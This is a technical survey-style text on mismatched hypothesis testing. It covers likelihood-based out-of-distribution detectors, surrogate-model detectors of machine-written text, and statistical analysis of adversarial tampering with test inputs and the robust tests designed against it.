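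Pérez-Guijarro proves that, if one-way functions exist, some problems can be learned efficiently from a suitable training distribution but not from the test distribution itself. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they exist.

The proof constructs a family of functions, each determined by a secret key of n bits. Anyone who has the key can compute the function easily, but no efficient algorithm can predict its values from random examples much better than guessing. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function on n special inputs so that its values on them spell out the key. If the test inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, a training set from the same distribution will almost never include a special input (for n = 100, the chance per example is about 10⁻²⁸). A training set that contains only the special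 inputs reveals the key, and the learner can then compute the function on all other inputs.

This does not contradict the theory of mismatched tests, because a learner can still get a better model of the true distribution by training on data from a different one. In the shortcut example, however, the best training data would come from the new setting, because the classifier would learn the right weight for x2 from them.

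The practical importance of the result is uncertain. The result depends on limited computing time, since a learner without that limit could learn the same functions from a moderate number of examples from the test distribution. Pérez-Guijarro also acknowledges that the construction relies on a few examples being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural problems have this property.

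## Detectors that threshold a learned likelihood

A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives an animal or vehicle label to any image, even a picture of a house number. Designers can add a detector that flags foreign inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Machine learning papers call these out-of-distribution inputs. The training data contain only known inputs, so the detector, like Hoeffding's test, has to work without a specified second hypothesis.

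One common design uses a generative model, which learns a distribution P̂0 over whole inputs. The detector flags an input x when its log-likelihood, log P̂0(x), falls below a threshold. Known inputs held out from training are enough to set the false alarm rate, but not to estimate how many foreign inputs the detector misses.

### Higher likelihood for foreign images

Many researchers expected such detectors to be reliable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a model that computes the exact density of an image. They trained Glow on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

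| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension makes the average SVHN image about 2,300 nats more likely than the average CIFAR-10 image under a model trained only on CIFAR-10. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted, so the gap was not due to a few outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

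Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well the likelihood from a related model, PixelCNN++, detects foreign inputs. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random foreign one, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.095 for CIFAR-10 (known) against SVHN (foreign) and 0.089 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, so the foreign input had the higher likelihood in about nine pairs out of ten.

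### A perfect model that fails

This can happen even when the learned density is exactly right. Suppose known inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, and the model has learned it perfectly. Foreign inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation in every coordinate. The log-likelihood is

log P0(x) = −½‖x‖² − 919

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates. This sum averages 1,000 for known inputs and 250 for foreign ones, so the foreign inputs score 375 nats higher on average. The standard deviations of the scores are only about 22 and 6 nats, so the two groups practically never overlap. A detector with 5% false alarms flags inputs whose ‖x‖² exceeds about 1,075, and almost no foreign input comes near that value. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch more.

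Zhang and Wischik (2022) give the one-dimensional version of this example in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. The AUROC is 0.295 with one coordinate, 0.020 with ten, and practically zero with 1,000. Adding coordinates has the same effect as adding observations to a test with negative drift.

The reason is that likelihood depends on more than the distance between two distributions. For data from any distribution Q, the average of −log P̂0(x) is

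H(Q) + D(Q‖P̂0)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q. Foreign data can therefore have a high likelihood because they are close to the known data or because they have little spread. In the example, the relative entropy of the foreign distribution with respect to the known one is 318 nats, but its entropy is 693 nats lower, which leaves the difference of 375. Nalisnick and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their images, suggesting that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

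Zhang and Wischik point out that thresholding a likelihood is the same as a likelihood ratio test against a constant alternative. In the terms of mismatched testing, P̂0 is correct in the Gaussian example and the mismatch lies in an alternative that nobody wrote down. The average of log(P̂1/P̂0) is then 375 nats lower under the true P1 than under P0, so no threshold can make both errors small. The true log ratio is

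log(P1(x)/P0(x)) = 693 − 1.5‖x‖²

which ranks inputs in exactly the opposite order. A test that uses it flags inputs with ‖x‖² below 462, and both of its error probabilities are below 10⁻⁵⁰.

A user who does not know the alternative could use a typicality test, which flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. The test relies on the observation that a model's samples may not lie in the region of highest density. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same observation. In the Gaussian example, the density is highest at the origin, while nearly all known inputs are about 31.6 units away from it. A typicality test would catch all the foreign inputs in this example.

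The typicality test would miss other foreign inputs. Suppose we remove every minus sign from known inputs. The sum ‖x‖² does not change, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality test can detect the difference, although a known input has all its coordinates positive with probability only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove more generally, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, that under a mild condition every test that reduces a single input to one number does no better than chance against some foreign distributions, even if it uses the exact P0.

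### Errors where there are no training data

Zhang and colleagues doubt that real image sets resemble the Gaussian example. They argue that nobody would draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If so, the house-number images in SVHN have zero probability under the true distribution, and a perfect model would detect every one. Their high likelihoods must then come from errors in the learned density.

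A model can make such errors and still seem excellent. Suppose P0 gives equal probability to each of a million known images and none to 10,000 foreign images. A learned model moves 1% of the probability from the known images to the foreign ones. Each known image then has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each foreign image has 10⁻⁶, so the model gives every foreign image a higher likelihood than any known one. Yet the average log-likelihood of known images falls by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the images the model generates are known ones. With 100 foreign images instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough.

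The mismatch is hard to notice because D(P0‖P̂0) is an average over known data. Maximum likelihood training minimises this quantity, so it barely penalises the model for placing small amounts of probability elsewhere. The relative entropy from the foreign distribution to the true P0 is infinite, but to the learned model it is only 4.6 nats.

Studies of trained models support this explanation. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* finds that models like Glow learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training images. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to give foreign images a low probability, and it could still give known images a high likelihood. So there are equally good models without the failure, but ordinary training does not find them. However, Zhang and colleagues used foreign images in training, which supplied the missing alternative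 as well as a better density.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a Glow model as the source of the known data so that they could compute the true density. They then trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from the first. With photographs of celebrities as foreign inputs, the learned model had an AUROC of 0.98 and the true density 0.96, even though the learned model fit the known data worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45.

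Zhang and colleagues consider this an odd consequence of assuming that known and foreign distributions overlap, and therefore a reason to doubt the assumption. It is unsurprising in mismatched testing, because thresholding P̂0 is the optimal likelihood ratio test if P̂0 happens to be proportional to P0/P1. An error in the learned density can therefore offset the error in the unstated alternative.

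### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models would not solve the problem. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when the same inputs are described in different coordinates. It falls where the new coordinates spread points apart and rises where they bring points together.

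They illustrate this with the change from ordinary to spherical coordinates, which reverses the result in the Gaussian example. The new density contains an extra factor of r⁹⁹⁹, where r is the distance from the origin. Foreign inputs are half as far from the origin as known ones, so this factor lowers their average score by 999 log 2 ≈ 692 nats relative to known inputs. The inputs are the same and the model is still perfect, but foreign inputs now score 317 nats lower than known inputs instead of 375 higher, and the detector catches practically all of them.

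Le Lan and Dinh show that changes of coordinates can produce any ranking of the inputs by density. One such change makes the density constant, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can flag anything. A likelihood ratio avoids this problem because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an input with zero density has zero density in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is positive everywhere, so the two papers' assumptions are incompatible. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test whether the CIFAR-10 and SVHN distributions overlap.

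The argument about coordinates also applies only to continuous data. Relabelling discrete values, such as the pixel values of digital images, does not change their probabilities, so the argument cannot explain failures in models that assign probabilities directly to those values. The lack of an alternative hypothesis still matters for discrete data. If each symbol in a long binary sequence is independently a one with probability 75%, the most probable sequence is all ones, but a typical sequence is about a quarter zeros.

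The 2018 figures show roughly how much a stated alternative would help. SVHN images average 2.389 bits per dimension under the model trained on CIFAR-10, but 2.057 under a Glow model trained on SVHN. A ratio of the two models would therefore favour SVHN by about 700 nats for an average SVHN image. For MNIST, the figure is about 310 nats. The errors in the CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST models are thus too small to prevent a comparison with the right alternative from distinguishing the foreign images. The false alarm rate is unknown without the likelihoods of known images under the foreign models.

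### Ratios against a background model

In practice the right alternative is unknown, and a detector needs a substitute. Ren and colleagues chose theirs after examining what the likelihood was responding to. In their Fashion-MNIST experiment, it had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of pixels that were zero, which mostly reflects how much of the image is empty background. They therefore divided each input into a background part and a content part, which they treated as independent. Their score is

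log(P̂0(x)/B̂(x))

where B̂ is a background model. If both models describe the background equally well, that part cancels and only the content affects the score.

To train the background model, they took known inputs and replaced each pixel or letter with a random one, usually with a probability between 10% and 20%. This damages the content but leaves the general statistics largely intact. They tested the method on images and on short DNA sequences from bacteria, where the foreign classes were those discovered after 2016.

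| Known inputs | Foreign inputs | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Bacteria known before 2011 | Bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The improvement is large on images but modest on bacteria, where the false positive rate was still 47% at a true positive rate of 80%. Ren and colleagues also chose the background model's settings using other foreign data, such as images of letters for the clothing experiment, so the method used some information about possible alternatives.

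Because the background model replaces P̂1, a poor choice brings mismatch back. In the Gaussian example, suppose P̂0 is exact and the background model B̂ is a Gaussian with standard deviation s in every coordinate. The table gives the average of log(B̂(x)/P̂0(x)), which should be negative for known inputs and positive for foreign ones.

| Background s | Known inputs | Foreign inputs |
|---|---|---|
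| 0.3 | −3,852 | −60 |
| 0.5 (correct) | −807 | 318 |
| 0.8 | −58 | 153 |
| 1.1 | −9 | −74 |
| 2 | −318 | −599 |

If s is below 1, the ratio ranks inputs in the right order. At s = 0.3, a threshold of zero catches only about 14% of foreign inputs, but changing the threshold fixes the test completely. If s is above 1, the order is reversed and the ratio fails in the same way as the plain likelihood. Adding random noise to the known inputs would produce a background model with s above 1, because noise increases the variance. Ren and colleagues' method suits foreign inputs that have the same background as the known ones but different content, whereas here the foreign inputs differ in spread.

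Real images show the same trade-off. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that, for a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, the background ratio raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.165 to 0.864 but lowered it on SVHN from 0.998 to 0.546. Another correction, which adjusts the likelihood for how well an image compresses, reached 0.932 on MNIST but only 0.490 on images of pure noise, where the plain likelihood was perfect. Zhang and Wischik show that this correction is also a likelihood ratio, whose alternative distribution gives simple images higher probability.

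Errors in the learned functions matter too. With ideal training, a classifier that separates known inputs from randomly altered ones should learn the same log ratio that Ren and colleagues compute from two models. When they tested such a classifier on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, its AUROC was 0.455, compared with 0.973 for the ratio of two models with only the amount of alteration adjusted. Because the ideal function is the same, the difference probably comes from how the networks behave on images unlike anything in either training set.

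Researchers still disagree about whether to rely on likelihood. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls it a central paradigm for generative models, while *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to correct it. The failure seems to be uncommon in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) tries to explain why.

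*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a move from likelihood to a model's internal representations. Its method converts an input back into the noise from which the model would generate it, then tests whether that noise looks like a standard Gaussian sample. In the 1,000-dimensional example, a test that treats the coordinates as 1,000 observations would catch the inputs with half the standard deviation and those without minus signs. It would miss known inputs with their coordinates sorted by size.

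### Scoring text with a surrogate

Detectors of machine-written text have the opposite problem. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) frames detection as a hypothesis test in which the first hypothesis is human writing and the second is text from a language model the user cannot access. The detector scores the text with a surrogate, a different language model that the user can run. This assumes that language models resemble one another more than they resemble human writers.

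The simplest detector, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it, computes the average log-likelihood of the text under the surrogate and treats a high value as a sign of machine writing. Let P0 be human writing, P1 the true generator and P̂1 the surrogate. Human text scores lower on average only if

H(P1) + D(P1‖P̂1) < H(P0) + D(P0‖P̂1)

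with all quantities measured per token, the word or word fragment that a language model processes. A surrogate unlike the generator increases the second term on the left. The entropy H(P1) depends on how the generator picks each token, and less predictable choices increase it. Either change can reverse the inequality.

Two widely used detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, compare each token's likelihood with the likelihood expected at that position under the surrogates, which corrects for some of the variation in predictability. But in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), the AUROC of Binoculars ranged from 0.993 to 0.002 depending on the generator's sampling settings. At the low end, Binoculars nearly always scored machine text as more human-like than human text.

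A background model also helps here. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of one surrogate, a base model trained on general text and a version tuned to follow instructions. Its score, EchoPrompt, is the average log ratio of the two versions' likelihoods, computed after a short preface that presents the text to the tuned version as its own answer to a user. With Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, EchoPrompt's average AUROC over five benchmark settings was 0.956, compared with 0.804 for the plain likelihood. At a false alarm rate of 1%, EchoPrompt detected 82% of machine texts, and the next best method, which also compares a base and a tuned model, detected 73%.

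### Changing the surrogate

*kNNProxy* (2026) adjusts a surrogate model to resemble the generator more closely, without changing the rest of the detector. On a benchmark covering several generators, this raised the average AUROC of Binoculars from 0.974 to 0.990, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 2.6% to 1.0%. Surrogate mismatch therefore caused more than half of the few ranking errors Binoculars made.

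*RepreGuard* (2025) compares surrogates of different sizes and designs on 1,000 pairs of human and machine texts from four generators. Llama-3.1-8B performed best, with an AUROC of 0.947 and a detection rate of 81% at a 1% false alarm rate. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.941 and outperformed most surrogates with 7 billion. RepreGuard scores a surrogate's internal activations instead of its likelihoods, so the comparison shows only that a larger surrogate is not necessarily better.

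Detectors did much worse on a harder test reported in *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026). Zhou and Zhan collected 3,000 social media posts from nine disasters, then made a proofread copy and two machine-written versions of each, using a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model. They tested 14 configurations of Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and language models asked directly for a verdict, with models from five families. They set thresholds using 6,000 separate texts from other disasters.

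The AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. At a threshold chosen for few false alarms, the best configuration detected 3.6% of the machine-written posts. Trying different model families therefore did not make detection work. The choice of surrogate may still matter, because the generator had been fine-tuned and even the original Qwen2.5-7B would have differed from it.

The posts were also short, so each gave a detector less evidence. If the scores of separate tokens were independent and roughly Gaussian, cutting a text to a tenth of its length would lower an AUROC of 0.974 to about 0.73. Shortness alone would not lower it to 0.5, and it cannot explain values below 0.5, where a detector tends to rate machine posts as more human than human-written ones.

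Zhou and Zhan trained a simple classifier on disaster posts, using the internal features of an existing social media detector, and it could tell the two kinds of post apart with an AUROC of 0.817. Much of this came from superficial differences such as hashtags, punctuation and length. Seven such features alone separated original human posts from the factual machine versions with an AUROC of 0.784. After Zhou and Zhan evened out the differences they had identified, the trained classifier's AUROC on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594.

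## Deliberately altered inputs

A mismatched test uses a wrong model of the data. An adversary causes a different problem by changing the data after they are drawn from P0 or P1. The test can then fail even if the assumed distributions are exactly right, and better estimates of P0 and P1 do not help, because the altered sample was not drawn from either one.

### Moving the empirical distribution

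Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas analyse an adversary who can replace the type T of a sample with any type T′ for which D(T‖T′) ≤ r. The test knows P0 and P1 and applies its usual threshold to T′. For a type I error, the original type no longer has to cross the decision boundary, only to come close enough for the adversary to push it across. The worst-case exponent is

min D(Q‖P0), over all Q and Q′ with D(Q‖Q′) ≤ r and D(Q′‖P0) − D(Q′‖P1) ≥ γ

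Q has to arise by chance, but the adversary's change from Q to Q′ does not lower the probability any further. By Theorem 9, the resulting exponent for small r is E − √(rθ) + o(√r), which has the same form as the square-root law for mismatch. Here the sensitivity θ0 is twice the variance of log(Qλ/P0) under the tilted distribution Qλ.

The derivation resembles the one for mismatch, except that P0 is fixed and Q varies. Near the boundary point Qλ, changing Q(x) by δ(x) changes D(Q‖P0) by Σ δ(x) log(Qλ(x)/P0(x)) to first order, and the constraint becomes ½ Σ δ(x)²/Qλ(x) ≤ r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest loss is then √(2rV), where V is the variance of log(Qλ(x)/P0(x)) under Qλ.

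Corollary 3 compares the likelihood ratio test's sensitivity to mismatch with its sensitivity to tampering. Let v(x) = Qλ(x)/P0(x). The sensitivity to mismatch is twice the average of (v − 1)² under P0. The sensitivity to tampering is twice the average of v log² v under P0, minus 2E0². Since v log² v never exceeds (v − 1)², the test is at least as sensitive to mismatch as to tampering at the same radius.

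For Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8) at threshold zero, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas give type I sensitivities of 1.136 for mismatch and 0.854 for tampering. By their own formula, these values belong to a divergence of order α = 2. For relative entropy both double, to about 2.27 and 1.71, and the ratio stays at 1.33. An adversary therefore needs a radius about a third larger to do as much harm as the worst mismatch. (The corollary also states a lower bound on the sensitivity to tampering, but its proof uses an inequality that fails when v is below 1. With P0 = Bern(0.5) and Qλ = Bern(0.0001), the stated bound is 0.021 and the actual value 0.008.)

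The table gives exact type I exponents for the Bernoulli test. The last column shows the share of ones the original data must reach before the adversary can push that share past the 42.0% cut-off.

| Radius r | Exponent, worst mismatch | Exponent, worst tampering | Share of ones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 42.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 0.307 | 39.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.215 | 0.228 | 35.1% |
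| 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 26.8% |
| 0.252 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The error exponents under mismatch and tampering both reach zero when the radius r equals the smallest D(P0‖Q′) over distributions Q′ on the boundary. At that radius, the ball around P0 touches the boundary, so mismatch can make errors typical. Tampering can do the same because the adversary can now move a typical sample from P0 to the boundary.

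With 20 observations and radius r = 0.01, the adversary can turn one 0 into a 1 when the sample contains eight ones. This raises the type I error from 0.000060 to 0.00042, compared with 0.0012 under the worst mismatch at the same radius.

Theorem 10 extends the law to Hoeffding's test, where the adversary can move the type across any part of the boundary around P0. The type I sensitivity is therefore a maximum over that boundary, and by Corollary 4 it is again no larger than the sensitivity to mismatch. In the earlier example with P0 = Bern(0.2) and a type I exponent of 0.037, the type I sensitivity is 0.160 for Hoeffding's test and 0.118 for the likelihood ratio test, which has a boundary on only one side of P0.

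The sequential version, Theorem 11, assumes an even stronger adversary, who sees all future observations and can alter the sequence as long as its type stays within r of the original at every step. Tampering then harms the test twice, by making errors more likely and by delaying the decision. The theorem bounds the product of the two exponents from below by approximately

(D(P1‖P0) − 2√(rθ0)) (D(P0‖P1) − 2√(rθ1))

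where θ0 is twice the variance of the log ratio under P1, and θ1 is twice its variance under P0. In the Bernoulli example at r = 0.01, this guarantees a product of about 0.81, compared with 1.56 without tampering. Because the result is only a lower bound, Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas do not compare it with the loss from mismatch.

### Why equal radii are not equal threats

Corollary 3 is a reason to worry more about wrong models than about adversaries only if both have the same radius, and the two radii have different origins. A user who estimates P0 from 5,000 binary observations has an expected model error of about 0.0001 nats, for which the worst-case exponent is about 0.33. An adversary who can overwrite one observation in ten can move the share of ones from 32% to 42%, which corresponds to a radius of 0.021 and an exponent of 0.18. More training data would shrink the user's radius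 but not the adversary's. The adversary also aims for the worst case, whereas random estimation errors partly cancel.

A divergence ball is also a poor model of an adversary who changes every measurement slightly, as attacks on machine learning systems often do. When measurements are continuous, a slightly shifted sample shares no values with the original, so the relative entropy between their types is infinite however small the shift. The ball suits an adversary who replaces a few observations.

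### Small changes to every feature

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) describes how such changes can make deep networks misclassify inputs with high confidence, and how attacks on traffic signs and speech recognition have worked in the physical world. The paper explicitly links adversarial examples to hypothesis testing, but it analyzes Gaussian data with known class means, not trained networks.

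The attacker in their model can change each feature by at most ε. Suppose an input has 1,000 independent features with variance 1, and each has mean 0.1 under the first class and −0.1 under the second. The likelihood ratio test adds the features and chooses the first class if the sum is positive. The sum has mean 100 or −100 and standard deviation 31.6, so the error is about 0.08%.

Now the attacker shifts every feature by 0.15 against the true class. For the first class, the mean of each feature becomes −0.05 and the mean of the sum becomes −50. The error rate rises to about 94%, although each feature has moved by only 15% of its standard deviation. The average log-likelihood ratio changes from 20 nats in favour of the true class to 10 nats against it, so the classifier is typically wrong with high confidence.

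This is the negative drift of a mismatched test, with features in place of repeated observations. The attacker applies the same shift to every input from a class, so the altered inputs also have a fixed Gaussian distribution, and the earlier formulas apply exactly. With 10,000 such features, the attack would raise the error from practically zero to practically 100%.

For class means μ and −μ and noise of standard deviation σ, Puranik and colleagues give the error of the ordinary linear rule under the worst attack as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

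(‖μ‖ − ε‖μ‖₁/‖μ‖)/σ

Here ‖μ‖ is the Euclidean length of μ and ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The drift reverses when ε exceeds ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖₁. The attack is most effective when the evidence is spread thinly over many features, because the attacker can use the full allowance on each. The table compares three problems that are equally easy without an attacker.

| Informative features | Mean of each | Error, no attack | Error, shift of 0.15 | Shift that reverses the drift |
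|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1 | 0.08% | 0.36% | 1 |
| 100 | ±0.316 | 0.08% | 4.8% | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | ±0.1 | 0.08% | 94% | 0.1 |

The example shows how tiny changes can overturn a confident decision, but it does not establish that deep networks fail for this reason, because a network's score is not a simple sum and its features are not independent.

Another possible defence is to detect the attack. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies an adversary who sees a sample of standard normal values and shifts some of them by a fixed amount, and derives thresholds beyond which nobody can detect the change. In the 1,000-feature example, altered inputs have sums unusually close to zero. A detector that flags sums between −48 and 48 raises false alarms on 5% of clean inputs and catches about 47% of altered ones. But if the attacker can shift each feature by 0.2,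 altered inputs from one class have exactly the same distribution as clean inputs from the other, and no detector can tell them apart.

### Rules designed for altered inputs

A defender who expects tampering can choose the decision rule with the lowest worst-case error. Jin and Lai (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hypothesis Testing*, formulate this as a minimax problem for samples that an adversary has modified. They treat attackers who know the true hypothesis separately from those who do not.

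Knowing the input's class matters if the attacker has to commit to one change in advance. In the 1,000-feature example, adding 0.15 to every feature causes errors on most inputs from one class but makes errors rarer for the other, so the average error is about 47% instead of 94%. An attacker who sees the input can do almost as well as one who knows the class, because the ordinary rule identifies the class in all but 0.08% of cases.

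For two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, the minimax rule under a per-feature limit is known. It uses the function

g(x) = sign(x) · max(0, |x| − ε)

which moves x towards zero by ε and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The minimax rule weights each feature by g of its class mean instead of the mean itself. It thus ignores every feature whose mean the attacker could cancel.

Puranik and colleagues propose a generalised likelihood ratio test instead. For each class, the test finds the permitted alteration that best explains the input, and then compares how well the two explanations fit. This amounts to choosing the class with the smaller value of

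Σ g(xi − mi)²

where mi is the class mean of feature i. The first ε of any discrepancy in a feature counts for nothing. Because the test estimates the attack from the input, it can take advantage of an attack that is weaker than the limit.

One of their test cases has ten features with noise variance 0.25 and ε = 1. One feature has mean ±2 and the other nine have mean ±0.5. They report the results as curves, but the error rates can be calculated from the model.

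| Rule | Error, no attack | Error, full attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 58% |
| Minimax | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3% |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | about 7 × 10⁻⁶ | about 9% |

The generalised test lies between the other two in both columns. It is more useful when many features have means just below the limit. In another case studied by Puranik and colleagues, with noise variance 1, two features have mean ±1.1 and eighteen have mean ±0.9. The minimax rule discards the eighteen, so even without an attack it is wrong 6% of the time, compared with 0.002% for the ordinary rule. They found that the generalised test did better than the minimax rule here when the actual attack was weaker than the limit.

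They also prove that the generalised test's error goes to zero as the noise vanishes, provided at least one feature has a mean larger than ε. Without such a feature, the test can be worse than guessing. In the 1,000-feature example, its calculated error under attack is about 94%, the same as for the ordinary rule. No test can have an error below 50% in that example, because the attacker could make the two classes identical by shifting each feature by only 0.1.

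For two classes, the same shift is the worst attack on all three rules, whether or not the attacker sees the noise in the input. With more classes, the attacker must also choose which wrong class to aim for, and the minimax rule is unknown. Puranik and colleagues suggest an approximate attack that aims at the class most easily confused with the true one.

### Attackers who respond to the test

The formulas for mismatch describe how a given test performs when the true distributions are fixed, but an attacker may study the test and then choose how to behave. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, make this objection to classification in general, where designers usually assume that the data do not depend on the classifier.

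In the 1,000-feature example, a defender who knows that the attacker shifts every feature by 0.15 could reverse the rule and be wrong only 6% of the time. But if the attacker then stopped, the reversed rule would be wrong on 99.9% of inputs. An error rate calculated for one attack is therefore little use for predicting what will happen after the defence changes.

Yasodharan and Loiseau model the problem as a game whose solution includes the attacker's distribution. Ordinary users produce data from a known distribution p. An attacker picks a distribution q from a set and incurs a penalty c(q), which might reflect the effort of tampering or the reduced value of a disguised attack. The attacker's payoff is the probability of escaping detection minus this penalty, while the defender minimises a weighted sum of the two error probabilities.

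The game between attacker and defender provably has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The attacker may have to choose q at random. The defender's best response is a likelihood ratio test of p against the average of the distributions the attacker might use. In this average, the whole sample comes from one unknown q, so the test statistic is generally not a sum of log ratios, one for each observation.

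As the number of observations grows, the error at equilibrium decays at a rate given by the Chernoff information between p and q*, where q* is the distribution that carries the smallest penalty for the attacker. This is the same rate as if the attacker always used q*. With enough observations the defender can detect any distribution the attacker is allowed to use, so disguise gains the attacker too little to justify a larger penalty. The result requires that no distribution in the attacker's set lie on p's side of the boundary between p and q*.

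In a numerical example with p = Bern(0.5) and q* = Bern(0.8), the computed exponents approached the predicted value, which the paper gives as 0.054. The condition fails when q* is Bern(0.9) and the attacker can use any probability of a one from 0.6 to 0.9. The test against q* has a cut-off of about 73% ones. Moving from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.6, but the attacker would then almost certainly escape that test, which raises the payoff by nearly 1. The attacker therefore has a reason to leave q*, and the exponent was about 0.032 instead of the 0.111 that the formula predicts.

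The game answers the objection only if the defender can estimate the attacker's options and costs, which Yasodharan and Loiseau consider somewhat realistic in applications such as image forensics. Their game also assumes that the attacker chooses a distribution rather than editing individual inputs, and that ordinary users never behave strategically. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) points to an extension of their game to sequential tests, and argues that considering adversaries who are active under every hypothesis is also reasonable.

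Another approach is to prove a worst-case guarantee, which holds whatever the attacker decides after seeing the test. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) proves one for a likelihood ratio test built on a particular pair of distributions from the two sets available to the adversary. The proof bounds the average contribution of each observation given all earlier ones, so the error exponents hold for every strategy, including those that react to past observations.

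*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) considers tests that may decline to decide when an adversary controls a random share of the observations. In its analysis, an error typically occurs when the adversary controls more observations than expected and the remaining ones also look unusual. The same reasoning applies to the Bernoulli test without abstention. If the adversary controls each observation with probability 10% and turns it into a 1, the type I exponent falls from 0.347 to 0.139. In a typical error, the adversary controls 22% of the observations, and 26% of the others are ones. The result is the same as for a mismatched test whose true P0 is Bern(0.19), so tampering and mismatch are equivalent in this case.

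An adversary who reads the whole sample before choosing which observations to edit is harder to describe as a distribution. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares this adversary with random contamination for a test whose log ratios lie between two limits, as in Huber's clipped test. If the limits are Δ apart, editing a fraction ε of N observations changes the total log ratio by at most NεΔ. Random contamination that moves each observation from one limit to the other with probability 2ε changes it by 2NεΔ on average. A test that withstands the random contamination therefore also withstands the adversary, with an added error equal to the chance that the contamination affects at most half the expected number of observations. With 1,000 observations and ε = 1%, this chance is about 1%.
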